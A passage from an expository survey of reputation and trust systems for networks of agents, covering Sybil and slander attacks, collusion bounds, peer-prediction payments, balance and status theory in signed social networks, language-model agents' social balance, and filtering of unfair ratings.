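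Seuken and Parkes argued in 2011 that such attacks are unavoidable if a method meets three reasonable requirements: it rewards reported work along a chain, ignores disconnected agents and doesn't depend on agents' names. Stannat and colleagues found that the argument left out the honest work an attacker must do to get its first link from a real agent. Once they counted that work against the attacker's gains, the impossibility result no longer held.

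Capping scores may not limit the harm an attacker can do. Personalised PageRank scores cannot exceed 1, but Stannat and colleagues note that an attacker can still use a single fake identity to obtain far more work than it contributes.

### Gaining rank by pushing others down

An agent that cannot raise its own score may still lower a competitor's. Suppose s trusts u with weight 1 and v with weight 0.5, and u trusts v with weight 1. Under maximum flow, v scores 1.5 and u scores 1. If u withdraws its trust in v, v drops to 0.5 and u ranks first, although u's score hasn't changed. Maximum flow is therefore not rank-strategyproof, even though it is value-strategyproof, meaning that no agent can raise its own score by misreporting or adding fakes. Stannat and colleagues describe it as rank-proof, but this holds only if agents cannot withdraw or misreport their own links.

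An agent can also use distrust to attack its accusers. In the five-agent network, suppose that a trusts x with weight 1 instead of 0.5. Under the Borgs equation, which adds up trust-weighted opinions and sets negative totals to zero, x gets 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If x now puts all its weight on distrusting b, the only solution is 0.6 for x and 0 for b. Retaliating has tripled x's score, and b's accusation no longer counts. In general, when two agents accuse each other at full weight, the one with more support from others keeps all of it, and the other's score falls to zero.

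A simple fix is for s to ignore a candidate's own outgoing links when scoring that candidate, as Borgs and colleagues do for voters. This returns x's score to 0.2 and makes x's fake identities useless to x, because s can reach them only through x. However, s must run a separate calculation for each candidate, and x can still lower a competitor's score because s counts x's links when scoring the competitor.

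Scoring agents by their shortest distance from s also prevents this. If u lies on the shortest path to v, then v is already further away than u, so u gains no rank by cutting the link. But rank-strategyproofness also weakens warnings. Because no report by u can move u above an agent that ranks higher, a customer's complaint alone can never push a well-established cheat below that customer.

Shortest paths also ignore most of the evidence. An agent that one of s's partners recommends gets the same score as an agent that all of them recommend. Tang, Seuken and Parkes (2010) studied this trade-off between informativeness and resistance to manipulation, measuring how informative a method is by how closely its scores match agents' true behaviour. PageRank and EigenTrust use most of the network but are easy to manipulate. Maximum flow and Sheldon and Hopcroft's method lie between them and shortest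 paths, which are hard to manipulate. A method that gives everyone the same score is impossible to manipulate but gives s no information.

Averaging PageRank with maximum flow reduces the effect of manipulation but doesn't eliminate it. With enough fakes, an agent's PageRank score can approach 0.5 but not exceed it, because the random walker has to leave the agent for a fake at every second step. If the combined score gives PageRank a weight of 0.2 and maximum flow a weight of 0.8, manipulation can therefore raise it by at most 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. That is a weak guarantee in a large network, because the average PageRank score among 1,000 agents is 0.001, a hundredth of the maximum increase.

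### A limit on the power to accuse

In the Borgs model, a lone accuser can lower its target's score by at most the accuser's own score. A similar bound holds for a group, because the absolute values of each agent's outgoing weights add up to at most 1.

Let C be a group of colluders that does not include the source, and let I be the total trust that outsiders place in its members. Each member's score t(u) is at most the positive trust it receives from outsiders and from other members. If p(u) is the share of its weight that u spends on trusting members of the group, adding these scores gives

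Σ t(u) ≤ I + Σ t(u) p(u)

and therefore

Σ t(u) (1 − p(u)) ≤ I

Let n(u) be the share of its weight that u spends on accusing outsiders. It can't exceed 1 − p(u), so

Σ t(u) n(u) ≤ I

The left side is the total weight of the group's accusations. It is at most the trust that outsiders place in the group, however many members the group has.

In the five-agent network, b has a score of 0.4 from s and uses it to accuse x. Suppose b instead trusts ten fake agents with weight 0.1 each, and each fake accuses x at full weight. Every fake has a score of 0.04, so the accusations still total 0.4. In a system that counted accusers, the count would rise from one to ten.

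Mutual praise doesn't strengthen the accusations either. If b and one fake trust each other with weight 0.9, their scores rise to about 2.1 and 1.9, but each has only 0.1 of its weight left for accusations, so the total weight of their accusations is again 0.1 × 4.0 = 0.4. TrustFlow lacks this protection because its agents have separate budgets for praise and flags. With its damping factor of 0.85, a group that praises only its own members can multiply its total score by up to 1/(1 − 0.85), or about 6.7, and its flags gain weight in proportion.

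The bound uses the scores after the attack, and an attack can change how much trust outsiders are able to give. If the colluders silence an agent that distrusts one of their supporters, the supporter's score rises and it passes more trust to the colluders.

*Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) presents a similar limit for votes. Its SumUp system limits the number of bogus votes to the number of attack edges, which are the trust links from real users to the attacker's identities, so an attacker gains no votes by having fake identities vouch for one another.

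Counting opinions can mislead even without fake identities. Alon, Feldman and colleagues, in *How Robust is the Wisdom of the Crowds?*, studied networks in which a few experts have first-hand evidence. Other agents adopt the majority view of the experts they are linked to, or choose at random if they have none, and an observer counts everyone's opinion. In one example, a tenth of the agents are experts, and three quarters of the experts are right. An adversary links each mistaken expert to four other agents, who adopt its view, and gives the correct experts no links. The wrong view ends up with 21/40 of the population.

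Alon and colleagues proved that a majority count is reliable with high probability if no agent has too many links. That result assumes a weaker adversary, who chooses which agents are experts but not which experts are wrong. A count of agents that distrust D is therefore weak evidence unless the observer knows how many of those agents dealt with D.

### What the limit allows

The bound caps the total weight of accusations, but an agent with little support can still be excluded easily. With 0.4, b can exclude x, whose support is only 0.3. If eight newcomers had support of 0.05 each, b could exclude all eight at once. Newcomers have few references, and specialists may have few customers able to judge them, so these agents are the easiest to exclude.

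The damage can also exceed the weight of the accusation. Since y depends entirely on x, an accusation of 0.3 against x removes 0.6 of trust from the network. In a chain of ten agents where each depends on the one before it, the same accusation against the first would remove 3.0. An attacker does the most damage with the trust it has by accusing an agent that many others rely on.

An attacker can also earn its trust honestly. A seller can build a good record on small sales and then cheat on a large one, which works because ratings usually ignore the value of the transaction. An accuser could similarly send accurate warnings about minor cheats until other agents relied on it, then make one false accusation against a valuable competitor. The bound would still hold, because the attacker's trust is real.

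In the Borgs equations, accusing x also leaves b's trust score at 0.4, and b can later move the same weight to another target. The score of x would then recover, but x might already have lost its contracts. To penalize a false accusation, a system has to detect that it was false and reduce the accuser's influence over later reports.

Some designers accept that attacks will sometimes succeed and try to limit the losses. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) bounds what an attacker can gain from Sybil identities instead of trying to prevent them. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) bounds honest users' losses under very pessimistic assumptions. In its protocol, the worst-case loss per user grows more slowly than the average number of interactions per user and does not depend on the number of users. The guarantee applies to every group of honest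 users at once, even if the groups have incompatible preferences. It covers only losses from dealing with bad partners, so an honest agent outside the group may still lose business to a false accusation.

### The price of free names

Friedman and Resnick calculated what a community has to give up to discourage whitewashing when names are free. In their model, agents meet at random and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two cheaters get 0 each. If only one cheats, it gets 2 and its victim loses 1. A share α of the agents leaves after each round, and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every name.

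With permanent names, agents can achieve nearly all the possible gains by cooperating with everyone except those who cheated in the previous round. If new names are free, an agent can cheat, gain an extra payoff of 1 and return as a newcomer. The community could threaten to stop cooperating forever after a single offence, but then one mistake or one malicious agent would end cooperation for everyone.

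Dues are the alternative: established agents sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway. To make a fresh start unattractive, the probability q of being cheated must satisfy

(1 − α)(2 − α) q ≥ 1

in a large population with few mistakes. The factor 1 − α is the chance that an agent stays for another round, and (2 − α)q is how much better an established agent does in that round than a newcomer. If a tenth of the agents leave each round, q has to be at least 0.58. The average payoff is then 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95 instead of 1.

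Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium can do appreciably better when α is below 0.3 and the population is large enough for mistakes to happen regularly. Schemes in which newcomers start with small jobs and build up trust are less efficient, because no one else gains what the newcomers lose.

An entry fee can replace the dues, but agents' owners differ in wealth. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, a rich player minds losing money only a hundredth as much as a poor one. With α at 0.1, the fee would have to be about 111 to stop the rich player from cheating and re-entering, but a poor player can expect to gain at most 10 from taking part, so it would stay out.

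One proposed defense against fake identities is an identifier that each person can obtain only once in a given community. An intermediary checks the person's real identity and signs the new identifier without seeing it, using a cryptographic method called a blind signature. Other participants then know that the holder has no second identifier of that kind, but not who the holder is. According to Such, researchers have built a version into a platform for software agents. That version depends on trusted identity providers. For AI agents, the limit would have to apply to the person or company behind them, since one operator can start any number of agents.

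Permanent identifiers make false accusations more serious. Friedman and Resnick assumed that the public history is accurate and left the reliability of reports for others to study. If the history can be false, a wrongly accused agent can escape its record by taking a free new name and paying the dues again, unless its identifier is permanent. In that case, the harm depends on how long the record counts against the agent, which is only one round in Friedman and Resnick's equilibrium with permanent names.

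### Paying for reports that agree

Another approach is to pay agents for honest reports. If nobody can check a report directly, a system can compare it with someone else's report on the same agent, a method economists call peer prediction.

Suppose 80 per cent of contractors are good and do 90 per cent of their jobs well, while the others do 30 per cent well. B and C have each hired D once. The chance that C's job went well is 0.85 if B's did and 0.52 if B's went badly. Paying B whenever its report matches C's would therefore fail to encourage honesty, because even after a bad job B would do slightly better by reporting a good one.

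Peer prediction uses B's report to forecast C's report and rewards B for the forecast's accuracy. If f is the forecast probability that C will report a good job, one suitable rule gives B 1 − (1 − f)² when C reports a good job and 1 − f² when C reports a bad one.

| B reports | Payment if C reports good | Payment if C reports bad |
|---|---|---|
| Good job | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| Bad job | 0.77 | 0.73 |

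If C is honest and the system's probabilities are correct, B does better on average by telling the truth, whether its job went well or badly. If the job went badly, B expects 0.75 from telling the truth and 0.64 from lying. If it went well, B expects 0.88 from telling the truth and 0.76 from lying.

Colluders can defeat this. If B and C agree always to report good jobs, each gets 0.98, compared with an average of 0.85 for honesty. If they agree to slander D, each gets 0.73, which is 0.12 less than for honesty and a small loss if D is a competitor. The slander is also stable, because when B expects C to report a bad job, B gets 0.73 for doing the same and only 0.27 for truthfully praising D. The payments can therefore lead honest agents to join a false accusation.

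They can also discourage a lone true warning. A seller may, as Such describes, serve almost everyone well but cheat a few chosen victims. If C knows that D cheats only C, it expects the other reports to be good. C would then get 0.77 for reporting the truth and 0.98 for hiding that D cheated it.

Jurca and colleagues, whose work Such summarises, designed payments that make collusion unprofitable. These payments have to outweigh whatever the colluders gain from the lie outside the system, and that gain may be unknown. Statistical filters that discard unusual ratings usually assume that dishonest ratings are a minority, and Such warns that the filters can do more harm than good when this is false. Hiding sellers' identities from buyers may work better against slander, because the colluders can't tell which seller is their target. But A would then need an intermediary to match it with D on the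 basis of D's record.

A method that uses only reports cannot always distinguish an agent that cheats from one that is falsely accused. Suppose all the reports about D are negative and come from one group. D may have cheated all its customers, or the group may have invented the complaints. The reports are identical in both cases, so any calculation based on them alone gives the same result. To tell the cases apart, A needs a report from outside the group or a verifier, meaning a person, program or model that checks whether a report is true.

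## What signed networks of people show

An agent that can't check a report still has to decide how much weight to give it, and the models described earlier rely on assumptions about this. Full signed propagation treats an enemy's enemy as a friend, while the Borgs model gives an enemy's opinions no weight. Researchers have tested these assumptions using records from Epinions, Slashdot and Wikipedia, where about 200,000 people in a similar position could state both positive and negative opinions of one another.

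### Balance, weak balance and status

Balance theory began with the psychologist Fritz Heider, who proposed in 1946 that people form friendly ties with those who share their attitude towards a third party and hostile ties with those who don't. *Structural balance in complex networks* (Vaccario, Górski and colleagues, 2026) reviews later research on the idea. Cartwright and Harary restated Heider's idea for networks. They took three people who all have opinions of one another, ignored the direction of the links, and multiplied the three signs. The triangle is balanced if the product is positive, which means it has either no distrust links or two.

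If everyone has an opinion of everyone else and every triangle is balanced, then either all the members are friends or they form two camps, with friendship inside each camp and hostility between them.

In the 1960s, James Davis proposed a weaker version of structural balance that drops the rule "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". Three people can then all distrust one another, and a network can split into any number of groups that distrust each other. Weak balance rules out only triangles with two trust links and one distrust link, as when two enemies share a friend.

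In status theory, a positive link means that the sender ranks the target above itself, and a negative link means that it ranks the target below. Suppose u trusts v and v trusts w. Balance theory predicts that w will trust u, because a friend of a friend is a friend. Status theory predicts that w will distrust u, because u ranks v above itself and v ranks w higher still. Status theory suits AI agents whose links mean "this agent does better work than I do", and balance theory suits those whose links mean "this agent is on my side".

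### Counting triangles

*Signed Networks in Social Media* compares how often each type of triangle occurs in the three networks with how often it would occur if the links stayed in place but their signs were shuffled at random. The table gives each type's share of all triangles in per cent, with the share expected by chance in brackets.

| Links in the triangle | Balance theory | Weak balance | Epinions | Slashdot | Wikipedia |
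|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three trust | Allowed | Allowed | 87.0 (62.1) | 84.0 (46.4) | 70.2 (48.9) |
| One trust, two distrust | Allowed | Allowed | 7.1 (5.5) | 7.2 (11.9) | 20.7 (10.6) |
| Two trust, one distrust | Ruled out | Ruled out | 5.2 (32.1) | 7.7 (40.6) | 8.0 (39.5) |
| Three distrust | Ruled out | Allowed | 0.7 (0.3) | 1.1 (1.2) | 1.1 (1.0) |

Both versions of the theory correctly predict that triangles with a single distrust link will be rare. They differ on triangles with three distrust links, where the weak version fits the data better. These triangles are about twice as common as expected by chance on Epinions and about 10 per cent more common than expected on Wikipedia.

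Slashdot looks like an exception only when some triangles are counted more than once. Vaccario and colleagues recomputed the figures and found that if two members of a triangle had rated each other, the original analysis counted the triangle once for each of their links. Counting every triangle once cuts the total from 1,508,105 to 579,565. Triangles with two or three distrust links are then more common than expected by chance, which matches Epinions.

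The choice of baseline matters even more. Shuffling signs across the whole network assumes that everyone is equally likely to give and receive distrust. Suppose that 20 per cent of all links are negative, but that for each of three users the figure is 80 per cent. At the network-wide rate, the chance that all three links between them are negative is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. At their own rates it is roughly 0.8³, or 51 per cent, so finding that they are mutual enemies would be little evidence about balance.

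In *Proper network randomization is key to assessing social balance* (2023), Hao and Kovács used a baseline that preserves each user's numbers of positive and negative links. With this baseline, three-enemy triangles were rarer than expected in all the social networks they studied, as Heider's original theory predicts. They also built an artificial network that obeys this theory, and the plain shuffle failed to detect that it did. The excess of three-enemy triangles therefore seems to come from a minority of users with many hostile links. A marketplace of agents would probably contain similar triangles around known cheats, even if no agent reasoned about the enemies of its enemies.

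### Following the direction of distrust

Working out how to propagate distrust requires knowing who judged whom, which triangles without directions don't record. *Signed Networks in Social Media* therefore also examines new links on Epinions and Wikipedia in the order that users made them. It considers each case in which one user rated another when both already had a link with the same third person. Those two earlier links can each have either sign and either direction, which gives 16 arrangements. For each arrangement, the paper compares how favourable the new ratings were with the ratings the sender usually gave and those the target usually received.

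On Epinions, status theory correctly predicted the direction of the difference in 14 of the 16 arrangements when compared with the sender's habits, and in 13 when compared with the target's. Balance theory was right in 8 and 7, about as many as expected by chance. The most common arrangement, in which a third person trusts both users, shows why status theory does better. The sender trusts the target more often than they trust people in general, but less often than other people trust the target, because a well-regarded sender is more demanding.

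Four of the arrangements are exactly the chains that propagation methods use, in which s has rated x and x has rated y.

| s's opinion of x | x's opinion of y | Cases on Epinions | s then trusted y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Trust | 178,051 | 97% |
| Trust | Distrust | 45,797 | 54% |
| Distrust | Trust | 45,925 | 30% |
| Distrust | Distrust | 11,215 | 23% |

The last row contradicts the rule that an enemy's enemy is a friend. When s distrusted x and x distrusted y, s later trusted y less than a quarter of the time, although 85 per cent of all links on the site were trust links.

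The result in the third row mostly reflects which senders are in it, rather than a tendency to hold an enemy's friendship against someone. The reported differences from the senders' habits imply that senders in the last two rows trusted only about 30 per cent of the people they rated, or slightly fewer. They were a little more favourable than usual to people whom x trusted and a little less favourable to people whom x distrusted, so a distrusted person's opinion had a weak influence in the same direction as a trusted person's. By contrast, a warning from someone s trusted lowered s's rating far below its usual level. This pattern is closer to the Borgs model than to full signed propagation.

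Tang, Hu and Liu (2014), in *Is Distrust the Negation of Trust?*, found more trust at the end of such chains. In their Epinions data, when s distrusted someone who distrusted y, and s had also rated y, s trusted y in 59.7 per cent of cases. They thought balance theory could explain the cases where s trusted y. But about 89 per cent of all links in their data were trust, so trust was still less likely than usual after two distrust links. They also counted links regardless of the order in which they were made, which may be one reason their figure is higher than 23 per cent.

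The rule that an enemy's enemy is a friend also failed on all three sites in Leskovec, Huttenlocher and Kleinberg's *Predicting Positive and Negative Links in Online Social Networks* (2010). They trained a statistical model to predict the sign of a link, and on every site the model treated a chain of two distrust links as evidence of distrust. When they predicted signs from balance theory alone, without any training, dropping the rule raised accuracy from 77 to 82 per cent on Epinions, from 84 to 87 per cent on Slashdot and from 58 to 61 per cent on Wikipedia.

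Leskovec and colleagues then tested balance theory's prediction that a whole network splits into two hostile camps. They searched for the division that put as many trust links as possible inside the camps and as many distrust links as possible between them. The best division they found for Epinions fitted 83 per cent of the links, whereas putting everyone in a single camp would have fitted 85 per cent. Two camps also fitted the real networks less well than random networks in which each user kept the same numbers of links. A single ranking of all users, which status theory predicts, fitted 79 to 85 per cent of the links, compared with 50 per cent for a random ranking.

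Researchers still disagree about how to define balance when links have directions. According to Vaccario and colleagues, one recent analysis of directed networks found the patterns that two proposed definitions predict, while another found consistent support for balance only with a coarser definition.

### How much other people's distrust helps

Guha and colleagues tested their propagation methods on a network of 131,829 Epinions users and 841,372 links. They hid 3,250 links, one at a time, and used 81 schemes to predict whether each hidden link was trust or distrust. The schemes combined the three treatments of distrust with three sets of atomic propagations, three ways of adding up paths, and three rules for turning scores into labels. Since always predicting trust would be wrong only 15 per cent of the time, they also reported errors on a balanced subset of 996 links, where guessing is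 wrong half the time.

The best scheme used one-step distrust and all four atomic propagations. It was wrong on 6.4 per cent of the links in the full test and 14.7 per cent of those in the balanced subset. Without distrust, the same scheme had error rates of 7.7 and 18.0 per cent, or about 42 more errors in the full test. Full signed propagation had error rates of 7.9 and 18.0 per cent, so it did no better than the scheme without distrust.

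These figures understate the value of distrust, because the scheme "without" distrust still used some. To label a user, it ranked that user by trust score among the people s had already rated, then copied the most common label among those ranked nearest. Those labels included s's own distrust, so the comparison measures what other people's distrust adds to s's own. Under a simpler rule that labelled a fixed top fraction of users as trusted, the scheme without distrust did no better than trusting everyone, with errors of 15.3 and 50 per cent. One-step distrust cut these errors to 9.6 and 25.3 per cent.

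Adding distrust seemed to make predictions worse when the schemes used only direct propagation and added up paths of different lengths, with a discount for longer ones. The table shows the results for the heavier of the two discounts, next to those for all four atomic propagations. The last two columns are estimates calculated from the two error rates, assuming the trust links in the balanced subset were typical of the rest.

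| Propagations | Treatment of distrust | Error, all links | Error, balanced subset | Distrust links missed | Trust links wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | Ignored | 7.7% | 18.0% | 33% | 3% |
| All four | One-step | 6.4% | 14.7% | 27% | 3% |
| All four | Full signed | 7.9% | 18.0% | 33% | 3% |
| Direct only | Ignored | 18.9% | 16.3% | 13% | 20% |
| Direct only | One-step | 9.8% | 20.5% | 36% | 5% |
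| Direct only | Full signed | 12.1% | 29.5% | 55% | 4% |

With direct propagation, adding distrust raised the error on the balanced subset but lowered it on the full set. The estimates suggest this is because ignoring distrust caught most of the distrust links but also flagged a fifth of the trusted users, so more than half of its flags were wrong. The best scheme missed about twice as many distrust links, but only about one in six of its flags was wrong. A marketplace choosing between the two would have to decide whether to risk hiring bad agents or excluding good ones, and a single error rate doesn't separate those risks.

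Guha and colleagues say that using distrust made predictions worse only with direct propagation. In three other settings, ignoring distrust also gave fewer errors on the balanced subset, but by at most three links out of 996. Full signed propagation along direct links, with no discount for long paths, did much worse. Under the simpler labelling rule, it got 36.5 per cent of all links wrong, more than twice the error of trusting everyone.

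Leskovec and colleagues got lower error rates without propagating trust or distrust over long distances. Their model used 23 facts about each pair of users. Seven were counts of links and shared neighbours, such as how often the sender gave distrust and how often the target received it. The other 16 counted each arrangement of links between the pair and a third user. On a balanced set of Epinions links, the model erred 6.6 per cent of the time, against 14.7 per cent for Guha and colleagues. The tests aren't comparable, though, because the 6.6 per cent covers only pairs with at least 25 neighbours in common. A contractor that has just entered a market would have few or no neighbours in common with anyone.

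The model also worked on sites where it had not been trained. A version trained on Wikipedia's votes predicted Epinions links with 92.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.4 per cent for one trained on Epinions itself. Accuracy in predicting Wikipedia's own votes reached only 80 per cent. Leskovec and colleagues suggest that this may be because the votes were public, had real consequences and drew on a candidate's long record.

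They also tried much simpler rules. One predicted that a sender would rate others as it usually did, and another that a target would be rated as it usually was. The first did well on two of the three sites, while the second did relatively poorly on all of them. A negative rating on these sites thus often reflected who gave it more than who received it. This is a reason to check how often an agent complains before passing on its complaint.

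### Distrust and missing trust

EigenTrust gives a known cheat and a stranger the same score of zero. This would matter little if distrust were just very low trust, an idea Tang and colleagues tested on 12,353 Epinions users. They calculated trust scores from trust links alone, then counted the declared distrust links among the lowest-scoring pairs of users. These pairs included fewer distrust links than randomly picked pairs did. With all the trust links available, the lowest-scoring pairs included about 6 of the 41,253 distrust links, while the random pairs included about 12.

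Both numbers are tiny because the test covered more than 150 million possible pairs, almost all of them strangers. The lowest scores went to people with no connection, whereas people who distrusted each other usually belonged to the same social circles. Pairs linked by distrust had a similarity score of 0.50, based on the products both had reviewed, compared with 0.68 for pairs linked by trust and 0.12 for random pairs. Some caution is needed because two different scoring methods and a combination of them gave identical figures in every test. Still, the large difference between strangers and people who distrust each other supports keeping trust and distrust as separate numbers.

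Tang and colleagues then asked whether distrust helps to predict who will trust whom. They gave each method the older trust links and had it predict the newer ones. Adding one-step distrust to a propagation method raised the share of new links it found by 6.0 per cent on average, and adding distrust to a matrix factorisation method raised it by 10.8 per cent. These are relative gains. With half of the trust links available, for example, propagation found 13.8 per cent of the new links without distrust, 14.4 per cent with one-step distrust and 14.2 per cent with full signed propagation.

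Leskovec and colleagues found a gain of similar size in a different test, where the task was to distinguish pairs of users with a trust link from pairs with no link. Random guessing would be right half the time. Including distrust links raised their model's accuracy from 56 to 59 per cent on Epinions and from 70 to 71 per cent on Wikipedia.

### Opinions without proof

None of the three sites recorded whether a negative opinion was deserved. A foe link on Slashdot meant a user found someone's comments uninteresting, and a negative vote on Wikipedia meant a user opposed a promotion. Epinions added distrust about six months after its launch, partly because it paid reviewers by readership and some of them were exploiting this. Some of its distrust links probably identified cheats, but the data don't distinguish these from links that expressed a grudge or a difference in taste.

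A correct prediction doesn't show that a judgement was fair. Suppose C falsely accuses D, and three of C's friends believe it and mark D as distrusted. A good model will predict that C's fourth friend will distrust D too. That prediction will be correct, even though it passes on a false accusation. Scoring a method by its accuracy on hidden links rewards it for reproducing the opinions in a network, including its prejudices.

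Positive ratings have a similar weakness. *Excess reciprocity distorts reputation in online social networks* (2016) reports that users on these sites return each other's links far more often than would happen by chance, and that a reciprocated link adds more to a user's reputation, on average, than an unreciprocated one. Some of that reputation may come from users trading favours.

The data also include only ratings that people chose to give. In 92 per cent of the distrust–distrust chains that Tang and colleagues found, the person at the start had never rated the person at the end. An agent would most need a propagated score in these cases, but the tests can't show whether the score would be right.

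### Do language-model agents form balanced relations?

The users were people, and agents built on language models may treat distrust differently. *Large Language Models can Achieve Social Balance* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2024) tested this with Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 8B, and Mistral. Each simulation had three agents running the same model. The prompt told each agent which of the others felt positively or negatively about whom, and asked it to update its own attitude to each of them. The simulations ran for ten rounds from each of the 64 possible combinations of starting attitudes.

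The results depended heavily on one word in the prompt. Groups of Llama 3 70B agents ended in balance in 100 per cent of simulations when the prompt described the attitudes as "appraisals", but in 19 per cent when it called them "opinions" in the same setting. For Llama 3 8B, the figure was 44 per cent with "appraisals" and 98 per cent with "opinions". Mistral groups reached balance in at most 23 per cent of simulations in any setting, and the balanced ones most often consisted of three mutual enemies, which only weak balance allows. The Llama groups mostly ended with everyone on good terms. In groups of ten, Llama 3 70B reached balance in only one of six settings, in two of its ten runs.

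These models are old, and the experiment gave them the relations as a list of signs, much like a textbook exercise. Llama 3 70B used the word "dissonance", a term from the psychology behind balance theory, in up to 14 per cent of its explanations. It may have been reproducing the theory rather than responding to the other agents.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulations with language-model agents, supports this suspicion. When given the instructions from those simulations, current models correctly identified the purpose of the experiment in 65 per cent of cases. The researchers also repeated five experiments under stricter conditions, which included hiding the purpose and removing instructions that steered the agents towards a result. The reported behaviours that vanished or reversed included balance in social networks.

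Larger networks of agents offer only indirect evidence. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) found that 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, a social network without human users, tended to follow others like themselves, as people do. But a follow link can't express distrust. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that interactions on Moltbook, another network of agents, closed into triangles more often than in nearly all the human networks used for comparison. Hostility seemed to spread less on Moltbook. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) found that negative posts drew many more replies than other posts, but most of those replies were neutral. A neutral reply doesn't show whether the replying agent would still hire the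 agent that posted, or what it would say about that agent if another agent asked.

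## Simulated attacks on reputation and signed-network algorithms

Some of the distrust links on Epinions and Slashdot must have been unfair, but nobody recorded which ones. Researchers therefore study the harm false reports do by adding or changing links in a recorded or artificial network, according to a script, and measuring how far an algorithm's scores or predictions move.

### Five kinds of attack

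*A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, 2007) sorts attacks into five classes by the attacker's goal. The survey mostly covers file-sharing networks and online marketplaces, but the classes don't depend on whether the participants are people or programs.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-promotion | Raises its own score with false praise | Two identities stage dealings with each other and report them as successes |
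| Whitewashing | Escapes its bad record | A cheat returns under a new name |
| Slandering | Lowers other agents' scores with false complaints | Several rivals report bad work from D |
| Orchestrated attack | Combines several methods and divides up the roles | One team praises another while it cheats |
| Denial of service | Stops the reputation system from working | A group overloads the server that holds the scores |

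In an oscillation attack, a type of orchestrated attack, a well-behaved team uses its good standing to slow the fall in a cheating team's scores. When those scores get too low to be useful, the teams swap roles. Colluders may never deal with each other directly, and may slander only agents that complained about another colluder. A search for tight groups of agents that rate each other highly would miss them, and Hoffman and colleagues considered a perfect defence an open problem.

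Slandering is easiest when anyone can file a report in another agent's name, when reporters don't have to show that they dealt with the target, and when all reports count equally. The table lists defences from the survey and the drawbacks or remaining weaknesses of each.

| Defence | Cost or remaining gap |
|---|---|
| Require signed reports | Colluders can sign their own lies |
| Require proof of a dealing | Colluders can buy a small job from the target and then lie about it |
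| Use only first-hand experience | Most pairs of agents have never dealt with each other |
| Ignore all negative reports | Honest agents can't warn others about cheats or self-promoters |
| Rely on pre-trusted reporters | A compromised reporter can do great damage before anyone notices |
| Give recent bad behaviour more weight | False accusers can exclude honest agents faster |
| Have a central authority charge for identities | The authority becomes a single point of failure |

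Designers also have to decide how strongly scores should react to complaints. One system in the survey estimates the probability that an agent will misbehave, and lets each user set the highest probability it will accept. A standard estimate is (bad + 1)/(good + bad + 2). If D has 30 good reports and 2 bad ones, its estimate is 9 per cent. It would take 8 more complaints to exclude D at a limit of 25 per cent, and 29 at a limit of 50 per cent. The formula counts true and false complaints alike, so the higher limit that protects an honest D from 28 false complaints would also let a dishonest D cheat 28 more customers. A newcomer with three good reports would exceed the lower limit after one complaint.

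### Filtering out unfair ratings

Statistical filters are meant to remove false complaints before they affect the score. In a beta reputation system, D's score is (good + 1)/(good + bad + 2), which estimates the probability that its next job will go well. The beta distribution also gives a range of plausible values for that probability. Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska proposed calculating this range for each reporter, using only that reporter's reports. If D's combined score falls outside a reporter's range, the filter discards that reporter's reports. It then recalculates the score and rechecks the remaining reporters.

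Suppose three honest customers each report nine good jobs from D and one bad one, while each false accuser reports ten bad jobs. If the filter uses the middle 98 per cent of the distribution, an honest customer's range is 0.53 to 0.99 and an accuser's is 0.00 to 0.34.

| False accusers | Score before filtering | Reporters discarded | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | None | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.67 | The accuser | 0.88 |
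| 3 | 0.45 | Everyone | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.30 | The three honest customers | 0.02 |

The filter completely removes the effect of a single accuser. With three accusers, it discards every report, and D gets the score of an unknown agent. With six, it makes the attack worse because it treats the honest customers as the outliers. The colluders only have to outnumber the honest agents that report on D, rather than all the honest agents in the network.

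TRAVOS, a trust model for software agents, checks reports against later experience instead of against one another. If C warns A about a contractor and A hires it anyway, A learns whether the warning was right. A then uses C's record on similar reports to decide how much weight to give C's next one. This works against agents that lie often, but not against a group that earns a good record before lying about D. Suppose a simple version multiplies each report's weight by its sender's past accuracy, and all nine reporters have been right 95 per cent of the time. Every report loses the same 5 per cent of its weight, so D's score stays at 0.30.

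Such a method may also leave the lie undetected. If A believes the accusation and never hires D, A gets no evidence that the accusation was false, and the accusers keep their good records.

TrustGuard, another system in Hoffman and colleagues' survey, gives more weight to reports that resemble the recipient's own experience and the other reports the recipient has received. The survey recommends this kind of filter only against small coalitions.

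### Scoring raters and targets together

A rater's other ratings may show whether it is trustworthy, even if A has never checked them. Kumar, Spezzano and colleagues, in *Edge Weight Prediction in Weighted Signed Networks*, give each participant two scores. Goodness, g, is the rating it deserves, and fairness, f, measures how close its own ratings are to what their targets deserve. If w(u, v) is u's rating of v, between −1 and 1, then

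g(v) = average of f(u) × w(u, v) over everyone who rated v

f(u) = 1 − average of |w(u, v) − g(v)| / 2 over everyone u rated

Fairness and goodness depend on each other, so the algorithm starts with every fairness score at 1 and updates goodness first, then fairness, in each round. Kumar and colleagues proved that there is only one solution and that the bound on the error in fairness halves with every round. To predict how u would rate v, the method multiplies f(u) by g(v).

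Kumar and colleagues tested this on six networks by hiding one rating at a time. The typical error (root mean square) ranged from 0.24 to 0.46, and the correlation between predicted and actual ratings from 0.40 to 0.65. This was better than most of the alternatives. But on Bitcoin-Alpha, where traders rate one another's trustworthiness, copying the rating that v had given u had the same error, 0.27, and a higher correlation. They called their scores robust because the scores still worked well after up to 90 per cent of the links were removed at random, but this tests robustness to missing data rather than to deliberate attacks.

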